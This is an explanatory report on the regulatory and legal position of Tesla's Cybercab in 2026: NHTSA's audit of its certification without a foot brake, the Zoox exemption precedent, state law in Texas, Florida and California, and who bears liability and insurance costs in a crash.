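A car has to meet every applicable standard, so good results on crash protection or stopping distance can't make up for a missing pedal.

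### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA estimated in its opening notice for the audit, AQ26002, that 1,000 cars were involved. It said it would examine Tesla's process and technical data, including how far the certification depended on treating certain standards as "inapplicable to the Cybercab".

Federal law prohibits introducing a noncompliant vehicle into interstate commerce as well as selling one, so Tesla's fleet cars had to comply even before any Cybercab was on sale. Selling a noncompliant Cybercab to a private buyer would be the most obvious violation.

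On 10 September, a week after opening the audit, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests. Lambert explains that Tesla is legally required to answer a special order, unlike an audit query, which is only a request for information. A responsible Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate.

Some of NHTSA's requests were about the operation, including the number of cars, the cities they served, and the roads and speeds Tesla allowed. On certification, NHTSA asked Tesla to identify the requirements it had decided did not apply, fully justify each decision, and explain how the cars could comply without a formal exemption.

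According to Carscoops, Request 9 required Tesla to hand over any information indicating that the cars failed a standard, even if Tesla considered the test or analysis invalid. This makes it harder for a company to submit only its favorable results.

Scott reports that an incomplete response to the order could bring a Justice Department lawsuit and penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would have to continue for more than 13 years to reach that ceiling, so the ceiling greatly overstates what Tesla would risk by answering one question a month late.

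Tesla's original deadline to answer NHTSA was 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, but NHTSA gave it until 30 October. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) notes that the agency had announced no violation when it reported the extension on 23 October.

Tesla responded, but the public version of its response contains only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA's staff can read the full response, but a prospective buyer can't. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported this on 6 November, and the response is the latest known step in the audit.

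### Tesla's reasoning is not public

Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* stated as fact that Tesla had decided some standards "simply don't apply". Electrek inferred this, as NHTSA had said only that it would look into whether Tesla had done so.

The other account, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026), is from a Tesla fan site. It reported in April that Tesla had engineered the Cybercab to comply directly with updated standards that allow for driverless designs. This is partly true, because NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards in 2022 to cars without steering wheels. But that change did not alter the foot-brake rule, which NHTSA was still quoting to Tesla in September 2026.

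Tesla's secrecy isn't good evidence that its answer is weak. Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold details of its robotaxi crashes, many of which turned out to be minor. A company might want to hide even a strong technical argument from competitors.

NHTSA's questions show that its lawyers expected the argument that some standards don't apply to a car with no driver. The lawyers also expected the argument that Tesla established compliance by temporarily attaching controls.

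### Do the standards apply if nobody drives?

Tesla was asked in Request 10 which standards it considered inapplicable because the car performs the entire driving task. Lambert expects Tesla's main defense to be that some standards don't apply for this reason. The law requires a vehicle to meet applicable standards, so the Cybercab can't violate a standard that doesn't apply to it.

The argument is most plausible for rules meant to give a human driver information. Mirrors, for example, are there for the driver to look into, so it is reasonable to question whether a car needs them if nobody in it drives.

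NHTSA has partly accepted this kind of reasoning before. In 2016, its lawyers told Google, which was designing a car with no manual controls, that software could count as the driver under some standards. But they did not think this satisfied the requirement for a foot brake, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

The brake requirement is harder because the sentence in FMVSS 135 specifies how the service brakes must be activated without mentioning a driver. Tesla therefore can't avoid it simply by showing that the Cybercab has no driver. The car has service brakes, but no foot control activates them. According to Carscoops, NHTSA reminded Tesla in the order that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision without a foot-operated service brake.

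Tesla could reply that such a literal reading defeats the purpose of the standard, which is to make cars stop safely. A pedal might even make the Cybercab more dangerous. That is a good argument for changing the rule or granting an exemption, but a weaker argument that the rule never applied. Congress created the exemption process for manufacturers whose sensible designs conflict with a standard.

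NHTSA's proposal to drop the pedal requirement also counts against Tesla, because the agency would have less reason to remove the requirement for driverless cars if it didn't apply to them. This isn't conclusive, since agencies sometimes amend a rule just to clarify it. Tesla could also go to court, where a judge would not have to adopt NHTSA's interpretation. But the judge would start with the text of the rule, which is the main problem for Tesla.

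So the defense might succeed for mirrors and fail for the brake. One failure would be enough to make the certification wrong.

### Could Tesla have certified the car with temporary controls?

NHTSA's opening notice described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. The word "permanently" matters because Tesla has built cars with removable controls. Teslarati reported in April that test cars at the Texas factory had temporary steering wheels and pedals, and the Cybercabs that Tesla began testing around Detroit in November also had temporary steering wheels.

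In requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asked whether a person could drive a Cybercab with attached controls, whether Tesla had relied on those controls to certify the car, and which standards depended on them. The test cars show that Tesla can attach controls, but not that it relied on them for certification. It may have attached them only so that test drivers could intervene.

If Tesla did rely on them, it would fit a Cybercab with a steering wheel and a working brake pedal, certify the car, then remove the equipment and use the car to carry passengers.

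The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling any part of a device installed to comply with a safety standard. It makes an exception if the company reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the device is inoperative, apart from testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair. That exception would not cover a Cybercab that takes its owner to work.

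If the standard requires the pedal, Tesla can't remove it from a car that people will ride in. If the standard doesn't require the pedal, Tesla could have certified the car without one, and the temporary controls add nothing to the argument that the rule doesn't apply.

Tesla might combine the two arguments. It could say that the Cybercab meets the standards for human-driven cars while its controls are attached, and becomes a driverless car, to which those standards don't apply, once they are removed. On this view, removing the pedal would disable nothing the law requires. But the argument works only if the foot-brake rule doesn't apply to driverless cars, which is the weaker part of Tesla's case.

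If Tesla removes the controls before delivering a privately bought car, the car must comply as sold. An owner who removed a working pedal after delivery would not be breaking the ban, which doesn't cover private individuals, but the car Tesla has offered has no pedal to remove.

Rivers wonders whether the car might have a hidden control. The touchscreen joystick is a kind of hidden control, but it works by hand, so it wouldn't meet a rule that requires a foot control.

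### The exemption that Zoox obtained

Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption. The agency can let a manufacturer build up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet a particular standard, for example if the manufacturer shows that they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that do.

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox initially certified its own vehicle in 2022 instead of seeking an exemption, although the vehicle, like the Cybercab, had no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certification and opened an investigation. The dispute lasted about two years, until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption.

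The exemption process was slow at first. Wccftech reports in *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter* that NHTSA acknowledged its exemption rules were "designed for traditional vehicles" and poorly suited to automated ones. Applications had required extensive follow-up, so the agency promised clearer instructions and faster reviews. In August 2025, it gave Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations and ended its investigation. Zoox agreed to remove or cover claims that its vehicles complied with federal standards.

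In July 2026, Zoox received the exemption it needed to run a commercial service and charge passengers, about four years after it first self-certified its vehicle, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

The Zoox case is the closest precedent for Tesla's. It suggests that NHTSA is unlikely to accept self-certification just because a company insists on it, but also that a disagreement can last for years without the agency forcing the vehicles off the road. Axios points out that NHTSA is now rewriting the rules it was enforcing against Zoox, which favors Tesla. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said of the agency, "I feel like we have a partner there."

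An exemption, which is limited to 2,500 cars a year, would have covered Tesla's first Cybercabs. NHTSA estimated in September that there were 1,000, and a few private sales in December would add little to that. But Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and the first million would take 400 years under that limit.

Asking for an exemption would also have been awkward, because Tesla would have had to explain which standards its car doesn't meet after telling NHTSA that it meets all the applicable ones. According to Tesla North, the company had said by April that it needed no exemption.

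A private owner would be in a clearer legal position with an exempt car than with one whose certification is in dispute. But NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, and it might require the manufacturer to keep operating the vehicles itself, which would rule out private ownership.

### Will the rules change first?

In June 2026, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* says the change would cover both hand- and foot-operated brake controls. The stopping-distance requirements would remain. EVwire adds that manufacturers would have to use another test to show that their vehicles can stop on command.

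Before a proposal can change the law, NHTSA has to consider public comments and publish a final rule, which takes effect on a stated date. In September, NHTSA said it had begun work on eight sets of rule changes, including ones for brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. It hoped to finish them "in the coming months" and stressed that the existing standards would stay in force until then. On 6 November, Rivers still described the foot-brake rule as an obstacle for Tesla.

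Besides the brake rule, Tesla might need the changes to the mirror and turn-signal standards, unless it is correct in arguing that those standards don't apply. NHTSA could finish one of these rules months before another.

The proposal covers vehicles designed *exclusively* for automated driving, so if a person can drive a Cybercab with attached controls, NHTSA will have to decide whether the car still qualifies. The answer to request 5 may therefore matter under the new rule as well as the old one. NHTSA could sensibly resolve this in the final rule by disregarding equipment used only for testing and recovery.

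The U.S. Code bans the sale of vehicles that don't meet the safety standards in effect when they were made. NHTSA would therefore judge a Cybercab built in December 2026 by the rules in effect that month, even if the agency abolished the pedal requirement the following spring.

In practice, a new rule would still help the owner a lot. NHTSA would have little reason to make Tesla add pedals to old Cybercabs after deciding new ones are safe without them. Tesla could also ask the agency to find that the earlier violation was inconsequential to safety, which would excuse it from a recall.

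Congress could also help Tesla by raising the limit on exemptions. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. A House proposal in early 2026 would raise it to 90,000. The limit was still 2,500 in September, according to Axios. Even 90,000 would be too few for Tesla's plans, but it would let Tesla sell plenty of cars to private buyers while also supplying the fleet.

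### What could happen to a car that Tesla has already delivered?

A buyer in Austin who receives a Cybercab in December 2026, while the audit is open, would not break federal certification law by riding in it, because that law is aimed at the companies that make and sell vehicles. Texas may have its own rules that depend on federal compliance.

If NHTSA closes the audit without finding a violation, nothing changes for this owner. The agency might close it because it accepts Tesla's argument, or because it decides a new rule has made the question unimportant. Closing the audit wouldn't mean NHTSA had approved the car, and the agency could investigate again if it learned something new.

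Electrek expects an outcome like this and wrote in September that the audit would more likely than not be a "nothingburger". NHTSA's support for driverless cars makes that plausible. The special order raises some doubt, because the agency's chief counsel has put the brake problem in writing and required a sworn answer.

**A recall** would affect the owner most. Under the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023), a manufacturer that has sold a non-compliant vehicle must notify the owner and provide a free remedy. It can repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price minus reasonable depreciation.

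Tesla carries out many recalls through software updates, but adding mirrors or a brake pedal would require a technician. Mirrors would be fairly easy to fit. A pedal would be more work, though Tesla has already installed pedals in its test cars, and the Cybercab's brakes are electric, so the pedal would not need a hydraulic line. Even with a brake pedal, the passenger would have no way to steer.

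If Tesla chose to give refunds, the owner would probably lose money. If the recall came a year after delivery and Tesla deducted 15% for depreciation, the owner would get back about $25,500 of the $29,990 price. The owner would also have made 11 subscription payments of $299, a total of $3,289, which the duty to refund the purchase price doesn't cover.

A recall doesn't by itself prohibit people from using their cars, and many owners of ordinary vehicles drive for months before getting the repair. A Cybercab owner has less control because Tesla could suspend the driving software until it had a remedy, and the car couldn't move without it.

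If NHTSA's findings halted sales, buyers still waiting for a car would be worse off than existing owners, because they would have paid a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit for a car Tesla could not lawfully deliver. Existing owners could keep their cars, but Tesla would have less reason to keep supporting a few dozen private customers if it could not add more. The federal ban on sales generally doesn't prevent an owner from reselling a vehicle bought in good faith, but Tesla's terms would still require its consent.

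Tesla, not the owner, would pay any penalties. Each non-compliant vehicle sold is a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $27,874. The maximum for 1,000 Cybercabs would be about $28 million. That is nearly the price of the cars but not much for a company of Tesla's size, so a fine alone would be unlikely to end the program.

Tesla might also settle the dispute as Zoox did, by seeking an exemption that would let it keep building a limited number of cars. The agreement would need to address the cars Tesla had already sold, since an exemption for future production wouldn't automatically cover them. Zoox didn't have this problem with private owners because it kept its vehicles.

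The owner could also face a recall unrelated to pedals, because NHTSA can order one for a safety defect even if a vehicle meets every standard. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence and records no crashes or injuries.

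That review is at an early stage, and NHTSA may reject the petition. If NHTSA finds a defect, Tesla can probably fix it with a software update. That would be far less trouble for an owner than a missing pedal, although the school-zone problem is more serious for a child crossing the street.

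## What do state laws allow, and who answers for a crash?

Texas allows a private Cybercab to carry its owner with nobody driving, and the owner needs neither a state permit nor a driver's license. Florida's law is about as permissive. In California, the owner couldn't use the car until Tesla obtained a permit for it.

In Texas, the owner of a private driverless car gets its traffic tickets and must keep it insured. Tesla would still be more likely than the owner to face a serious lawsuit, because a person who can't steer or brake is rarely to blame for how the car drives.

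### The conditions in Texas

Texas first passed rules for driverless cars in 2017, in chapter 545 of its Transportation Code, and rewrote them in 2025. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a car with a Level 4 or Level 5 system may drive itself on public roads, with or without a human driver inside, if it meets six conditions:

1. It can obey the state's traffic laws.
2. It has a recording device that the manufacturer installed.
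3. Its automated driving system complies with federal law, including the FMVSS.
4. If the system fails, the car can bring itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision.
5. It has a Texas title and registration.
6. It has at least the liability insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

These conditions apply to both fleet and private cars. None of them requires a steering wheel, and a 2021 Texas law exempts cars built only for automated driving from state equipment rules that exist to help a human driver.

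Cities can't add their own conditions. If Austin's council wanted to keep private Cybercabs off the streets around a stadium on game days, it could not pass a rule aimed at driverless cars.

### The permit that companies need

SB 2807 also requires companies that carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver to hold an authorization. The requirement took effect on 28 May, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced in June that it had begun enforcing it (TxDMV, 2026).

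A private owner in Texas doesn't need the authorization. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* states that the scheme doesn't cover "individually owned vehicles, operated for personal use."

TxDMV's exclusion from the authorization requirement depends on who owns the car and what they use it for, and a private Cybercab meets both conditions. Someone could still argue that Tesla needs an authorization because its software drives the cars and it collects $299 a month for the software, which looks like carrying passengers "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise," the phrase in the law. A court could disagree with TxDMV, but nobody has much reason to bring the case while the agency is satisfied.

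An owner could lose the exclusion by using the car for business. A florist who sent bouquets across town in a Cybercab would be transporting property commercially. Doing that without an authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, punishable in Texas by up to 180 days in jail. Each day of the violation counts as a separate offense. Tesla's terms also prohibit delivery work that the company has not approved.

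Tesla almost certainly holds an authorization for its own fleet, because it has run a commercial driverless service in Texas ever since doing so without one became a crime. Authorization holders must also give TxDMV the identification number, year, make and model of every car, which would explain how the state could count 420 autonomous Teslas in September.

The authorization is weak evidence that a company's cars drive well. The applicant acknowledges that its cars meet the six conditions and certifies that it has sent the state a plan for emergency workers. TxDMV must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and does not expire. When TxDMV drafted its rules, one member of the public wanted driverless cars to pass a driving test, and the City of Austin wanted companies to disclose when a car has no driver controls. TxDMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles*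 (2025) that it had no power to require either.

If a company's cars have caused serious injury or are likely to, TxDMV can restrict or suspend the company's authorization after giving it time to fix the problem. According to TxDMV's guide for police officers, the department can act only against authorization holders, so it has no such power over a private Cybercab.

If TxDMV suspended Tesla's authorization because the software kept running red lights, the robotaxis would have to stop, but private Cybercabs with the same software could legally keep driving. Tesla would probably pause them too, since it would be reckless not to. But the decision would be Tesla's unless NHTSA intervened or the fault was so bad that the cars no longer met the first of the six conditions, that they can obey traffic law.

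### Does Texas require the car to meet federal standards?

The third condition requires the car to be "equipped with an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law," including the FMVSS. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, an owner's car might not meet this condition, depending on how a court reads that phrase.

Read literally, the phrase covers only the driving system. No FMVSS sets how well driving software must perform, so the Cybercab's software would have no standard to violate. The missing brake pedal would be a fault in the vehicle, so it would fall outside this condition.

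This reading gives the reference to the FMVSS almost no effect, but courts usually assume that legislators meant their words to have some effect. The law also defines the driving system as both hardware and software, so a lawyer could argue that the hardware that applies the Cybercab's brakes is part of the system and breaks the federal rule requiring a foot control.

The literal reading seems slightly better, because the Texas Legislature could easily have written "a vehicle in compliance" but didn't. On the other reading, an adverse finding by NHTSA would make it illegal to use a private Cybercab in Texas, even one Tesla had already delivered. The owner would probably face an ordinary traffic fine, because the misdemeanor applies only to unauthorized commercial use.

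For now, the issue is theoretical, because NHTSA has not rejected the certification.

### Florida asks for no permit

Florida has no equivalent of the Texas authorization. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, amended in 2019, allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with or without a person inside, and nobody needs a license to operate it. The driving system counts as the operator while it is engaged. Tesla therefore needed no special state driving permit for its driverless Model Ys in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and a private owner wouldn't need one either.

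Florida law requires federal compliance more clearly than Texas law does. Florida's title law, section 319.145, requires an autonomous vehicle registered in the state to keep meeting the federal standards that apply to it. This covers the whole vehicle, so a finding that the brakes violate those standards would be harder to avoid in Florida than in Texas.

Section 627.749 of Florida law requires driverless cars working for a ride-hailing network to have at least $1 million of liability cover. A Cybercab that only takes its owner to work falls under the rules for ordinary cars, which have long required $10,000 of cover for damage to other people's property and $10,000 for injuries to the car's own occupants, whoever was at fault.

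Florida may nonetheless be the riskier state to own the car in. Its courts treat a car as a "dangerous instrumentality," so an owner who lets someone else drive is liable for that driver's negligence even if the owner did nothing wrong. A statute caps an individual owner's liability in most such cases at $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per crash, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance.

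It is unclear whether the doctrine applies when software, rather than another person, is driving. An injured person would argue that the owner put a dangerous machine on the road and should pay for the harm it causes. The owner would answer that the doctrine was made for people who choose who drives their car, whereas Tesla chose the software and didn't offer an alternative. Until a Florida court decides, an owner there would be wise to carry much more insurance than the minimum.

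### California requires the maker to have a permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three kinds of permit for automated cars: testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and *deployment*, which includes selling such cars to the public. The manufacturer has to hold the permit, so a private buyer can't apply for one instead.

Tesla has had the safety-driver permit since the mid-2010s. In 2025, it also obtained a charter permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which lets its employees drive paying passengers. At the start of 2026, it had neither of the permits that allow a car to drive with nobody responsible for it. A person still supervised every Tesla in the Bay Area service in December, which suggests that Tesla still had neither permit.

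A private Cybercab was therefore unusable on California's public roads at the end of 2026. Also, none of the eight cities that Potter lists as supported is in California.

A California deployment permit can cover privately owned cars. In 2023, the state gave Mercedes-Benz one for a Level 3 system in cars that it sells to ordinary customers. To get a permit for the Cybercab, Tesla would have to certify that the car meets the FMVSS or has a federal exemption, carry $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, and show the state's DMV evidence from its testing. Zoox could meet the federal requirement with the exemption it has for its vehicle, but Tesla would have to rely on its own certification, which NHTSA is auditing.

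California also handles traffic tickets differently from Texas. Since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. In Texas, the owner of a private car pays the fine for the same violation.

| | Texas | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit for a private driverless car | None | None | The maker needs a deployment permit |
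| Must meet the FMVSS | The driving system must; the vehicle arguably | Yes | Yes, unless it has a federal exemption |
| Who receives a traffic ticket | The owner | The 2019 law doesn't specify | The maker receives a notice |
| Would state law allow a private Cybercab in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No |

Florida buyers would still have to wait for Tesla to start deliveries there.

### A crash in Austin: the ticket

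Suppose a Cybercab is driving its owner home in Austin while the owner reads email. The car runs a red light, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Her damages for medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $200,000.

The automated driving system was the operator because it was engaged. But an officer can't fine software, so under Texas law the ticket goes to the company if the car is running under a company's authorization, and otherwise to the owner. Tesla would have gotten the ticket if a Robotaxi had run the light, but in this case the owner, who was reading email, gets it.

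Under Texas's 2017 law, a Cybercab's owner might not have been responsible for its traffic violations. The law held the owner of the automated driving system responsible, and that could have been Tesla if it only licensed its software to the customer. In SB 2807, the Texas Legislature made the vehicle's owner responsible instead. Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 545.454* (2026) shows the new wording in the state's code.

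The fine would be modest, and in Texas, pleading no contest to a ticket doesn't count as admitting fault in a later lawsuit. The larger problem is that the owner can't avoid the next ticket by driving more carefully. If the software misread a certain traffic light on the way to work, the owner could get several tickets before Tesla fixed the error, and the only way to prevent more would be to stop using the car on that route.

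A crash also creates duties, such as stopping, giving information and helping the injured. SB 2807 lets the car itself or a person acting for it carry them out. A Cybercab can stop and contact Tesla, but it can't put pressure on a wound, so the owner should call an ambulance and help the cyclist, whatever the software is doing.

Police would have a harder time knowing whom to ticket if a Tesla employee had been driving remotely. TxDMV told the City of Austin that a remote operator isn't a "human driver" under the law, because a human driver must be in the vehicle. But the rule that sends tickets to the owner applies only when the driving system is engaged, and the system may not be engaged while an employee is steering. An officer could reasonably treat the employee as the driver under ordinary traffic law. This uncertainty could matter because Tesla has reported crashes by employees who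 were driving remotely.

### Whom can the cyclist sue?

The cyclist can name both the owner and Tesla in a lawsuit, but she would need to prove different things against each.

To win against the owner, she would probably have to show **negligence**, meaning that the owner caused her injury by failing to take reasonable care. Reading email isn't negligent in a car that gives its passenger no driving duties. Texas doesn't make people pay for a crash just because they own the car, and under SB 2807 the owner wasn't the operator. The 2017 law defined the operator "solely" for traffic compliance. SB 2807 replaced "solely" with "including," which gives the owner a better argument that the definition also applies in a civil case.

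An owner could still be negligent in other ways. A jury might well blame an owner who kept dismissing a week of warnings about a dirty camera, who had watched the car run that light twice before and told nobody, or who opened a door into the path of a bicycle.

Tesla could be negligent too, for example if it knew about the faulty junction and left it on the map. If a remote employee caused the crash, the case would be much like one against a delivery company whose driver hit someone.

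The cyclist's other claim against Tesla is **product liability**, which concerns the condition of the car instead of anyone's carelessness. To prove a design defect in Texas, she must show that a safer alternative was feasible and that the defect caused her injury. She might argue that a radar or lidar sensor would have prevented the crash, or that an earlier version of the software handled the junction correctly. Her experts would need the car's recordings and Tesla's engineering records.

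Texas gives manufacturers some protection if a product complied with a federal safety standard covering the risk in question. That is unlikely to help Tesla here, because no federal standard covers how software responds to a red light.

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in the Florida Keys involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

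That driver had a duty to watch the road and bore two-thirds of the blame. A Cybercab has no driver, so most of the blame would fall on Tesla or the other people in the crash, unless the owner had been careless.

Texas juries assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. If the jury gave Tesla 90% and the owner 10% for ignoring a warning, the owner's share of the cyclist's $200,000 would be $20,000. The cyclist could still collect the full amount from Tesla, because Tesla would bear more than half of the responsibility, and Tesla would then have to recover the $20,000 from the owner. If the percentages were reversed, she could demand the full $200,000 from the owner.

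### What the owner's insurance would pay

Texas requires ordinary drivers to carry at least $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure, $60,000 for all injuries in one crash, and $25,000 for property damage. The same minimums probably apply to a private Cybercab.

This is somewhat uncertain because SB 2807 also treats every automated vehicle as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes. A ride-hailing driver in Texas needs $1 million of cover while carrying a paying passenger. But those rules apply only when the driver is logged in to a ride-hailing network or on a ride-hailing trip, and an owner riding home from work is doing neither. If Tesla later lets owners add their cars to its fleet, the $1 million requirement will apply during paid rides.

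The minimum would cover the owner's $20,000 share in the first example. In the second, where the owner owed $200,000, the insurer would pay $30,000 and the cyclist could seek the remaining $170,000 from the owner.

The more common difficulty may be that the insurance pays nothing, because liability insurance covers what the owner legally owes, which is nothing if the owner isn't at fault. The cyclist has good reason to sue Tesla over a broken leg. But if the Cybercab had only bent her $900 bicycle, the experts needed to prove a software defect would cost many times what she could win. The sensible solution would be for the owner's insurer to pay small claims quickly and recover the money from Tesla, but the state doesn't require this.

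An owner may not be able to get a suitable insurance policy. Self-driving cars carry risks that standard auto policies don't usually cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), although insurers have begun to change this. Insurers price an ordinary policy on the driver's age and record, which don't affect how a Cybercab drives. Six days after Tesla opened orders, *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reported that the insurance company Roamly was offering Cybercab owners what it called the first policy of its kind. A buyer should get a written quote before paying Tesla's nonrefundable deposit, and check that the policy covers a crash in which nobody was driving.

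### Do Tesla's terms accept responsibility?

Tesla makes owners buy their own insurance even though its software does all the driving, so the owner bears at least the first cost of a crash. Muller found the sales agreements unclear about how the company and the owner would divide liability. By contrast, Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

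Under the agreement Tesla already uses for FSD (Supervised), customers are "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle" and for any traffic violations. If they have a dispute with Tesla, it goes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment.

The first of these terms makes sense for a product that a person has to supervise, but it would be absurd for a Cybercab, whose owner can't operate it. The other two could easily reappear in the Cybercab's terms. If Tesla capped its liability at one monthly payment, an owner whose $29,990 car drove into a wall might recover $299.

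Such a cap would not affect the cyclist, who never signed the agreement and could sue Tesla for the full $200,000. The cap might not hold against an injured owner either, because Texas law presumes that limiting damages for injuries caused by consumer goods is unfair. It would be most likely to hold if the owner lost only money, for example through a damaged car or weeks of taxi fares.

### Who may ride alone?

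Driverless cars could be most valuable to people who can't drive, and Texas law lets many of them use one. Tesla's own rules are much stricter for some people.

**A person without a license** may ride alone in Texas, because SB 2807 doesn't require a licensed human driver while the driving system is engaged. A blind person or someone who gave up driving because of seizures could own a Cybercab and commute in it. Choosing a destination doesn't make a rider the driver, because the law excludes that choice from its definition of driving.

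The exception ends when the software stops driving. If Tesla let owners steer with the touchscreen joystick, anyone using it to get around a parked van on a public street would be a human driver and need a license. An owner who can't see would need someone else to steer. Owners without a license might also find it harder to buy insurance, since insurers normally ask for a license number and a driving record.

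**A drunk adult** can probably ride home legally. In Texas, driving while intoxicated is a crime only if the person is "operating" the vehicle, and SB 2807 makes the software the operator. Some doubt remains because the offense is in the Penal Code, not the traffic code, and Texas courts have read "operating" broadly enough to cover people who did little more than start an engine. A prosecutor could argue that telling a Cybercab to go home is similar. That argument seems weak if the passenger has no control over how the car drives, but it would be strong if a drunk owner touched the joystick.

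Florida's offense also covers anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. That phrase should exclude a Cybercab passenger for the same reason, unless a working joystick is within reach.

The drunk owner could break the law by bringing an open drink. Texas bans open containers of alcohol in cars on public roads, but exempts passengers in vehicles designed or used mainly to carry people for pay, such as taxis. The exemption covers Robotaxi passengers. The owner of a private Cybercab could argue that it covers them too because Tesla designed the car as a taxi, but a judge would have to decide.

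**A child** riding alone is the hardest case. SB 2807 sets no minimum age for a passenger, but other Texas laws limit what a parent can do. It is a crime to leave a child under seven in a car for more than five minutes without someone aged 14 or older, so a parent can't send a six-year-old to school alone. Children under eight generally need a child seat unless they are at least 4 feet 9 inches tall. No comparable rule stops a parent from sending a 12-year-old across Austin, though a parent who knowingly put the child in danger could be charged with child endangerment.

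Tesla doesn't let minors ride alone in its own service. A late-2025 version of its *Robotaxi Rider Rules* required passengers to be 18 to book a car or ride alone. Those aged 13 to 17 could ride as guests with a parent's consent, and younger children couldn't ride at all. The Blaze, a news outlet, later reported a minimum age of eight, though minors still couldn't ride alone. The car it described had room for three passengers and an empty front seat, so it must be the Model Y, and the lower minimum may not apply to the Cybercab.

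These rules are for taxi passengers, and Tesla may write different ones for owners. The lending restriction already has a similar effect. A 16-year-old who borrowed a parent's Cybercab would break no Texas law about driverless cars, but would need Tesla's authorization through the app. The owner's 80-year-old mother, who no longer drives, would also need it, though she could ride alone in a Cybercab she bought herself.

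## Would a steering wheel solve the problem?

A steering wheel and pedals would answer most of Electrek's objection, because the owner could drive the car wherever the software isn't allowed to. In December 2026, Tesla was not selling a Cybercab with these controls and had not announced plans for one, although its board chair once said the company could build it.

### "If we have to"

Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, told Bloomberg in an interview on 28 October 2025 that the Cybercab "can have a steering wheel and pedals" if Tesla had no choice. The Star's *Tesla's Cybercab backup plan* (2025), which carries the Bloomberg article, reports that Denholm saw the Cybercab as the affordable car that investors had nicknamed the Model 2. She also cited the precedent of the Model Y, which Tesla had originally meant to have no steering wheel or pedals but then sold as an ordinary car.

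It is less clear what would force Tesla to do the same again. In *'If We Have To'*, Stumpf (2025) took Denholm to mean that federal regulators might insist on the controls, and Denholm did talk about working with regulators if Tesla couldn't sell a car without those controls. Electrek (2025) pointed to the software instead. Tesla expected the Cybercab to provide most of its growth in production, which couldn't happen if the car was unable to drive itself.

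Musk rejected the idea three days after the interview. In *Tesla Cybercab steering wheel dilemma gets final answer from Elon Musk*, Klender reports Musk's argument on the *All-In* podcast that people only think they want to drive. Musk asked how often an Uber passenger had wished to take over from the driver, and answered "0.0 times."

The comparison leaves out the service area. Uber passengers have no reason to take the wheel because the driver can usually take them where they want to go, but they might want to if the driver refused to go past the edge of West Miami. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, had made a similar argument to the television host and car collector Jay Leno, who seemed skeptical about removing the wheel. According to Fortune (2025), Moravy said that people on a plane or train have no control either. That argument works for a Robotaxi passenger, but a Cybercab owner,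 unlike a train passenger, can't simply leave the vehicle behind when it breaks down.

Tesla's position was much the same before Denholm's interview. After the 2024 unveiling, Moravy and the design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, reportedly told a shareholder that they had no plans for a version with controls because demand for the driverless one would be almost unlimited. Teslarati based this on the shareholder's posts on X. In the same posts, the shareholder wrote that Teslas with Hardware 3 could become robotaxis without new hardware, which Tesla has since admitted is wrong. The executives' confidence in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what Tesla might do later.

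In April 2026, an observer saw about 60 Cybercabs with steering wheels outside the Texas factory. Gasgoo's *Why Did the Tesla Cybercab Revert to a Steering Wheel?* suggested that Tesla might sell them as traditional cars. Tesla has not offered any for sale. The steering wheels are consistent with its practice of adding temporary controls for test drivers.

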